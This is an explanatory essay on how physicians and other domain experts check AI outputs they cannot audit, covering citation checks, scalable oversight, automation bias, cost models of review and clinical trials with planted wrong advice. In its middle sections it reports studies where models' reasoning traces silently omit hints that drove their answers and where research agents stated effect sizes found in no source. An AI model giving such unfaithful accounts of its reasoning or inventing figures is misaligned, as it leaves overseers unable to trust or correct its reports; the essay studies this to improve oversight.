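# How domain experts check AI outputs when they cannot check the AI's reasoning

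## What an expert can and cannot check in an AI output

Expert oversight of AI means having a person trained in a field check an AI system's output in that field before anyone acts on it. For example, a physician might review a suggested treatment, or an agronomist might review advice about a crop disease. These experts know their subject but usually don't know how AI systems work. They either can't see how the system reached its answer or can't follow what they see. They still have to approve or reject the output, so it matters which parts of it they can check.

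In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to AI agents that search the web and write up what they find. The researchers compared the answers with Cochrane reviews, in which specialists collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and write a short conclusion. One question was whether surgery helps patients who have bled into the brain. OpenAI's o3-deep-research answered that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve the chance of a good recovery and may reduce deaths.

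Both trials are real, so a doctor who looked them up would probably be reassured. But the agent wrote about *early open* surgery, while the reviewers wrote about surgery to remove the clot, which surgeons can also do through a small opening in the skull. The agent's sentence may be true and still steer the doctor away from an operation that might help. Jung and colleagues class it as a reversed treatment effect, which is a little harsh given the difference in scope, though the distinction would make little difference to the patient.

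### Four levels of checking

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the checking of an AI answer into three steps: checking the sources, the AI's interpretation of them, and its conclusion. Ashoo is a physician writing about medical answers, but the steps apply to most outputs that rest on evidence. A fourth step, which Ashoo does not include, is checking what happens to the patient afterwards.

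An expert can check whether each cited work exists and contains what the AI attributes to it. Ashoo calls this step straightforward, and in the brain-bleed case it would take a few minutes, but it catches many errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), a test built on American orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of the model's citations matched the bibliographic record in every detail. At most that share were useful, since an accurate reference can still point to a study that doesn't support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had measured this problem in an older model, GPT-4 with web search, in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* The model's links worked, but around 30% of its individual statements had no support in any source it gave. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) suspect that a row of citations can even lead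 readers to stop checking, though nobody has tested this part of their model of how readers behave.

Checking the AI's interpretation takes longer. The expert has to know the evidence well enough to notice an overlooked exclusion criterion, a conflicting result or a finding the AI has overstated. In the brain bleed example, the expert would ask which patients the two trials admitted and whether people in the comparison group could have surgery later. Jung and colleagues report a clearer example, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" supported the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, as a way to prevent heart disease. The Cochrane reviewers had rated the certainty of that evidence low to very low. Opening the links would not reveal this mismatch unless the reader also judged the studies behind them. Experts also sometimes disagree. Two doctors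 compared AI statements with the matching Cochrane review, classified each as supported, contradicted or neither, and agreed on 69% of them.

The next thing to check is whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and fits the case at hand. An AI can summarise several studies correctly but combine them badly. As Ashoo points out, every citation can then be legitimate and every sentence defensible while the recommendation is wrong. Research agents seem to go wrong most often at this step. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work and found failures of synthesis in 18, and failures in finding or choosing sources in 6. The sample is small, but newer models still have the problem. The best of seven models tested in September 2026 scored 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the Cochrane review itself blocked from its searches. The score combines how much of an answer is correct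 with how much of the reviewers' conclusion it covers. The reviewers' own conclusions, scored by the same method, got 0.95.

An expert also has to check whether a conclusion fits the particular case, since one that holds for the people in the trials may fail for a patient who is twenty years older and takes a blood thinner. To catch this, the expert has to think the case through more or less from the beginning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, which would explain why a very accurate model can add so little to a doctor's performance. Trials have not yet tested this directly.

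The last level is the outcome, or whether events show that the output was right. One clinician can rarely judge this, because patients can recover after bad advice or die after good advice, and it takes many cases to see whether a system's advice tends to be good. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall rate. An outcome check therefore needs records and someone whose job is to add them up, and it comes too late to help the patients in those records.

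### Why the reasoning is out of reach

These are all checks on the output and its consequences. Checking the reasoning might seem simpler, as when a senior doctor asks a junior one, "How did you get there?"

One obstacle to checking is length. In Jung and colleagues' study, o3-deep-research made 9,174 separate factual statements in 268 paragraph-length conclusions, or about 34 per paragraph. The doctors who labelled such statements by hand reported spending an average of six minutes on each, so checking a single paragraph would take about three hours and twenty-five minutes. This rough estimate is probably low, because those doctors had a finished Cochrane review to compare against and a doctor with a new question may not. It also leaves out the roughly eleven searches and page visits behind each paragraph, any of which could have misled the agent.

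The AI's reasoning may also go outside the expert's specialty. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can confidently say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but can't say what it is. If the AI has picked one of four possible diagnoses and the cardiologist rules out a different one, three remain. Identifying the right one would take three specialists, each ruling out one wrong answer. The paper's claim that even the best experts know only a single narrow area is overstated for a good general physician, for example, but any one reader will have to take on trust some parts of an argument that draws on cardiology, pharmacology and statistics.

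Many current models write out a reasoning trace, a text that sets out steps on the way to the answer. The model generates this trace in the same way as the rest of its output, so the trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached the answer. In Ashoo's words, the physician may be looking at "a plausible explanation rather than an auditable account". Older explanation tools, such as those that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, have a related weakness. They work out an approximation after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that two of them can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

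Researchers can test how often a trace omits something that influenced the answer. They put a misleading hint into a question, select the cases where the model follows it, and check whether the model mentioned the hint anywhere in what it wrote. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) followed such a hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of cases, the model did not acknowledge it in either the final answer or the trace.

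In the other roughly 88% of cases the hint did come up somewhere, so a trace can give an expert leads, and a bad step in it is a good reason to distrust the answer. But an expert can't tell from a trace that looks sound whether it is one of the minority that leave out what mattered, and the size of that minority is hard to measure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of the same question, the measured rate of faithful traces varied from 69.7% to 82.6% depending on which classifier judged them. These tests also work only because the researchers planted the influence and knew what to look for. With a real patient, nobody knows what might have influenced the model.

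Peng and Feng distinguish auditability, which concerns reviewing the records of a process, from explainability, which concerns how or why an output came about. A log of the pages an agent opened, kept by the software around the model, is an audit record, unlike the model's explanation of why it trusted those pages. Jung and colleagues used logs to establish that some agents had reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their retrieved sources, which would have been hard to discover from the agents' own accounts alone.

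### Scalable oversight and the place of the expert

AI researchers call the general problem "scalable oversight", a term that covers methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their human supervisors at the task being supervised. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" might also refer to handling many outputs. "Scalable oversight" is older and still more common.

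Such methods are hard to test because somebody needs to know the right answers to tell whether people have supervised a system well, and if the system is better than everyone, nobody does. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the more capable one.

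*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. In its example, which comes from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They may question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not consult a clinician or a medical text. Once they are satisfied, clinicians score the result against what they could have got from the model themselves.

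The experiment that Bowman and colleagues ran included no experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and the researchers scored them with the answer keys. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right, though they may also have talked longer about the harder questions. Recchia and colleagues think part of the gain came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. If so, the participants were contributing some knowledge that the model lacked, and they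 will have less of it to contribute as models improve.

Later work has mostly kept experts as scorers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, is about helping non-experts direct a model that builds software, and it treats expert supervision as the standard for them to approach.

In a clinic, there is no second expert who already knows the answers. The doctor reading about brain surgery is the supervisor, in the same position as the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment. The doctor knows far more than they do but also cannot look up whether the AI is right. Professional rules deliberately give the doctor this role. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, said in 2024 that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI. As Ashoo notes, the same policy accepts that physicians may be unable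 to explain how a system reached its recommendation.

### How a reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in aviation. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading mammograms made both kinds of error.

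A doctor who rules out surgery because the AI reported no benefit commits an error of commission, even though nobody operates. If the AI never mentions the patient's blood thinner and the doctor doesn't think of it either, that is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to guard against because an expert who checks the sources, interpretation and conclusion starts from what is on the page. The systems that Jung and colleagues benchmarked left out between 55% and 85% of the facts in the Cochrane conclusions.

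Automation bias is a person's tendency toward over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting an output that is right.

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The expert rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

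Over-reliance doesn't always come from bias. A doctor with four minutes and no access to the trial report may accept a wrong answer simply because they have no way to find the error. An omission also fits in the top right-hand cell of the table if leaving something out counts as an output, because the output then implies that there is nothing else to consider, and the expert has accepted this.

An expert deciding whether to accept an AI's output doesn't yet know whether it is right. They can count how often they accept outputs, but that number alone is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are right. An expert who accepts all 100 makes the correct decision 90 times but catches none of the ten errors. A stricter expert who rejects 30, including all ten errors, also rejects 20 good outputs, and so makes the correct decision only 80 times. Which of them is the better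 reviewer depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with losing a good answer.

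## Deciding how much checking is worth its cost

An organisation can answer that question, at least roughly, by putting numbers on both kinds of mistake and on the reviewer's time. Call p the chance that an output contains an error with real consequences, d the detection rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer catches) and L the loss if one gets through. Checking then saves p·d·L per output on average. Against that stand c, the cost of the check, and the cost of false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of the good outputs, and each such rejection costs F, a check pays when

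p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

Suppose 5% of outputs contain a serious error, each missed error costs 2,000 dollars, a check costs 50 dollars, and there are no false alarms. Without checking, errors cost an average of 100 dollars per output, so a check pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than half of them. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves an average of 80 dollars per 50-dollar check. If the reviewer catches only 16%, the saving falls to 16 dollars, and the organisation would lose less money by not checking. A detection rate that low is realistic, since junior clinicians caught 15.8% of the errors in one study that Ashoo describes.

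Dropping a bad check leaves the 100 dollars of expected loss in place, so the organisation has to find a better check or stop using the AI for that job. False alarms also raise the share of errors, d, that a reviewer must catch to justify the cost of checking. If the reviewer rejects 10% of good outputs at 200 dollars each, that adds 19 dollars per output, and d must exceed 0.69. If the reviewer rejects 20%, checking costs more than it saves even when the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

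### How long to spend on a check

The detection rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the worked example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5 / (600 − 10)). Above that rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(p/0.0085), where p is the proportion of drafts that are wrong. That comes to about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and under a minute if 1% are.

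Surprisingly, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. A better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't change the quality of the finished work until the AI is good enough for the reviewer to skip the check. This result depends on the shape of the search curve, and it changed when Lijo tried other shapes. For any shape, though, a reviewer who overrates the AI checks less and lets more errors through. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes that only 1% are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but everyone together loses about 34 minutes overall. Underrating the AI by the same factor loses about 7 minutes, so it is safer to start by checking too much. In this example, a reviewer would need 352 clean drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking.

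Lijo's only experiment on this used an AI reviewer, so people may behave differently. The reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% actually did, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

The rule's result also depends on whose losses it counts. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to check for their own benefit, while the employer has more to lose from an error. Suppose a missed error costs a hospital 2,000 dollars but costs the reviewer only the equivalent of 500. Even with a detection rate of 0.8, a check saves the reviewer 20 dollars on average but takes 50 dollars' worth of effort, so a rational reviewer skips a check that the hospital would want.

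In the model, workers end up doing the task themselves, giving it to the AI and checking, or giving it to the AI without checking. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can move them from one of these choices to another, so a better AI can make the finished work worse, because people who do the task well but check badly may stop doing it themselves.

### Whether checking leaves any time saved

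The second rule is that using the AI, checking its output and fixing any errors should together take less of the expert's time than doing the task unaided. A check that
passes the first rule but fails this one isn't worth doing.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built from real professional tasks, estimated both sides for 220 tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert tries the AI once and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is

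M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the AI's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the share of drafts that are good enough. GPT-5 produced drafts about 90 times faster than an expert, and graders preferred its draft to a human expert's 39% of the time. Once the researchers counted review and rework, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the expert kept asking for new drafts. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been slower than with no AI at all. On these numbers, about 28% of drafts have to be good enough just to break even.

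The formula understates the time AI saves by treating every losing draft as one to redo from scratch, even though graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". But it overstates the savings by assuming that reviewers never miss a mistake. Both models are also old, but a better model can't eliminate the 109 minutes of review. Lijo calculates that even if every GPT-5 draft were fine, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 3.6 times faster.

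The time AI saves is only useful if the work is still right. Lijo reworks the results of an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it got it right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. That is about 47 minutes saved for each extra error, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less time than that. An organisation can time its own reviewers, as researchers have done in simulated consultations, but it needs to count their errors as well.

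### Why a check can cost as much as the work

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Solving a large maze takes a while, but anyone can see in seconds whether a drawn route crosses a wall. Conclusions drawn from medical evidence are rarely so easy to check. To check an AI's claim that surgery doesn't help after a brain bleed, a doctor has to read and weigh the trials, including any the AI left out, which is most of the work of reaching the conclusion. Ashoo asks, "Why use an AI at all?" One answer is that it can still help to find and organise the evidence, or suggest a diagnosis the doctor had not considered.

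The work of checking also recurs. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that an author structures a scientific paper's argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten doctors in a hospital ask an AI the same question, it would take less work for one of them to check the answer properly and keep a record for the others than for all ten to check it separately.

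Huang and colleagues give a small example using data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician took 172.5 seconds per case and got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output on screen, the clinician took 116.8 seconds and got 39.5% of cases fully right, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. Under their model, these figures imply that the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, and the 9% rests on one extra correct reading, so the result is better treated as an example of the calculation than as a finding about radiologists.

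### Over-reliance as a response to cost

If checking takes this much work, people who accept a wrong answer may have made a sensible choice about how to use their time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had been about as hard as doing the task itself.

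Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion over-relied more on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves. On hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance (estimated difference 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but didn't find one.

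They then changed how much effort it took to use the explanation. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions (such as "left, up, right"), over-reliance rose on both medium and hard mazes, and people did no better than they did without an explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

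In a study with 114 people solving hard mazes, participants also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last study, people gave up more of their possible reward to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read, though the sums were a few cents at most.

This is good evidence that the effort checking takes affects how much people check, but it is weaker evidence about doctors. The stakes were low, the participants needed no expertise, and every wrong answer came with a visible fault in its explanation, which isn't true of real AI explanations. An AI's written explanation for rating a clinical trial as trustworthy may contain no visible fault even when the rating is wrong.

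Later work fits the account fairly well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of people using AI advisers and finds that features that make an answer easier to verify, such as sources, have the more reliable effects. Explanations may only make the answer feel complete, and in one of the studies they led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. Jain and colleagues found something similar when people fact-checked sentences written by an AI. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust, while adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance.

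The junior clinicians in Ashoo's example did not catch more errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is harder to explain with a cost-benefit account, which predicts that they would try harder. But the cases were simulated, so a missed error harmed no patient and probably had little consequence for the clinicians. They may also have lacked the knowledge to find the errors however hard they tried.

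### Rare errors are easier to miss

The rule so far treats p and d as separate numbers, but research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggests that they move together. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women.

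*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying one was there (a standardised difference of 1.80), but the analysis found no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from other things. Someone who expects nothing to be wrong therefore needs more evidence to report a problem. The analysis also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, though, so the true effect may be smaller than the average suggests.

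Lapses of attention also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI. As a model's errors become rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, and verifying its output can become more expensive. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. In both cases, 20 errors per 1,000 outputs get through.

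That is possible, but the laboratory results are less discouraging. At the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people would miss about 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 trials at 50% prevalence, and about 3 of the 10 targets at 1%. They missed a larger share when targets were rare, but fewer in total. A more accurate AI will therefore often still lead to fewer missed errors, unless people also use it much more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so that harmful approvals rise by half.

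The strength of the effect is also uncertain for experts reading text. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used pictures, and Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Experts reviewing AI outputs often don't find out for months, if ever. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses. As true examples become rarer, people broaden the category and start to see examples that aren't there, which for a reviewer would mean more false alarms.

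The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce where it occurs. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Adding reviewers may not help either, because a majority vote misses any target that most of them miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), researchers combined up to seven judgments per image. In one of their studies, with targets in 10% of images, misses increased as they added judgments.

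Rewards can reduce the effect, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports, but they become expensive as errors become rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this for reviewers whose pay depends only on whether the final output is correct. In the running example, with a detection rate of 0.8, the bonus per correct output needed to cover 50 dollars' worth of effort is 1,250 dollars when 5% of outputs are wrong. It rises to 12,500 dollars when 0.5% are wrong, because the effort then almost never changes the result. Where someone can observe the checking, paying for it directly avoids part of this problem, and in Huang and colleagues' model it increases the range of workers who check.

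### Which claims to check first

An expert with fifteen minutes can't check every claim in a long answer, but can use the rule to decide which to check first. The expert estimates p·d·L for each claim, divides it by the minutes the check would take, and starts with the highest number. The figures below are invented examples for an AI answer about a patient with a brain bleed.

| Claim in the answer | Chance it is wrong (p) | Detection rate (d) | Loss in dollars (L) | Minutes | Dollars saved per minute |
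|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose of the drug that reverses the patient's blood thinner | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5,000 | 2 | 119 |
| The trials tested the operation this patient would have | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2,000 | 10 | 28 |
| The two cited trials exist and reported these results | 0.05 | 0.95 | 500 | 2 | 12 |
| The share of strokes that are bleeds | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

The claim about the operation is the most likely to be wrong, and checking it would save the most in total. The dose is still the first thing to check, because the doctor can look it up in two minutes and a mistake would be serious. If ten minutes of the doctor's time costs 50 dollars, the last claim isn't worth checking. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are enough to tell 119 from 0.5.

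The likelihood of an error depends partly on how the AI produced the claim. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to verify every reference that a model generates, but to check only a 25% sample, spread across the different kinds of item, when a tool extracts data from papers it has been given. The distinction is sensible, but the 25% figure is the same whatever the stakes. Checking a sample also leaves any errors in the other 75% uncorrected. A sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. It takes 59 checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of items are wrong, and 299 to be equally confident that fewer than 1% are.

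Ease of checking varies even more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of verifying a scientific claim. Formal, computer-checkable proofs are at the top, followed by runnable tests and physical experiments. Human judgment and another model's opinion are near the bottom. An expert can often move a claim up this list by asking for it in another form, such as a calculation to rerun instead of a paragraph to assess.

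The AI's own confidence can help experts decide which whole outputs a person should review. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many outputs will need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

It also helps to know what kind of error to look for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and, more rarely, for anything that belonged to a category. They missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the others. Rarity explains part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when both kinds were equally common. Asking "Is the dose right for this patient's weight?" is therefore probably better than saying "look for mistakes". Specific questions are especially useful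 for catching omissions, which never appear on a ranked list of claims. A doctor who writes down "blood thinner" before reading the answer can check whether the answer mentions it.

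## Catching wrong clinical advice

The value of a check depends heavily on the share of errors it catches, and few organisations know that share for their own checks. Some of the most direct measurements come from medicine, where researchers have knowingly given doctors wrong AI advice and recorded how they responded. The doctors generally did badly, though how badly depends on what the researchers compared them with.

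### Wrong suggestions on a scan

Radiologists sort mammograms (X-rays of the breast) into numbered categories called BI-RADS. Low numbers mean that any findings are benign and high numbers mean that cancer is likely, so the category largely determines whether a woman goes home or has a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

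| Radiologist's experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, an inexperienced reader got two or three of the 12 mammograms right, and a very experienced one got five or six. Readers also got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying. Over all 40 mammograms, this works out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. The fake AI was right on 70%, so an inexperienced radiologist would have done better by copying every suggestion.

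The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category. In a real clinic, that error can lead to more tests for a healthy woman.

The table compares readers' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but doesn't show their accuracy when working alone. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if these readers would have got 70% right unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points and right ones raised it by 10.

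*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of the blood vessels as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

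The very experienced readers still saw something suspicious in 11 of their 30 readings with the AI, but they did so equally often without it, so the AI may have had nothing to do with those 11 readings. Some studies would count all 11 as over-reliance. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty), classed an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

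Nine readers are too few to establish that experience protects anyone, and it may protect less when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see, but on the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the AI, compared with 71% without it.

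### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

A reader can look again at the location of a false mark on a scan, but a chatbot's advice comes as a written argument for a diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues tested what doctors do when such an argument is wrong (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient descriptions) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references.

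The researchers randomly split the doctors into two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

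The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a score that covered more than the final diagnosis. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the answers. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

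The difference between those averages is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Simple subtraction assumes the two groups were equally able and answered equally hard vignettes. With 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily put more of the stronger ones on one side. A statistical model can estimate the effect of such differences and remove it. Here the adjustment widened the gap, most likely because the group with flawed advice had a slight advantage to begin with. If that advantage was worth 2.4 points, the flawed advice must have lowered the group's average by 14.0 points to leave it 11.6 behind. Unanswered vignettes can also skew the averages, because some are harder than others.

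Both figures are averages over all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the whole loss came from those doctors, they lost about 40 points on each flawed case. This estimate is rough, partly because a doctor who caught an error in one case may have ignored good advice in the next.

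Doctors appear to have done a little better on their final diagnoses. They were right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice (adjusted difference 18.3 points). Over six cases, three pieces of wrong advice led to about one extra wrong diagnosis per doctor. Most of the planted errors therefore didn't change the final diagnosis, because the doctor either rejected the advice or never read it.

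The trial was small, with fewer than the 25 doctors per group that the researchers had planned. The result also rests on only three flawed vignettes, whose flaws might have been unusually easy or hard to spot. Sánchez notes that the trial can't show whether the AI course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

### Bad advice from a machine or from anyone

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that the result may show the effect of bad information from any source. A doctor who gets a wrong opinion from a senior colleague, or a wrong result from the laboratory, will probably also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. Both groups in the trial had advice from an AI and differed only in whether all of it was right, so the gap between them can't show that doctors trust machines in particular too much.

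Some evidence supports the objection. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians got the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This suggests that much of what researchers have called automation bias is the ordinary difficulty of rejecting plausible advice when you aren't sure of the answer.

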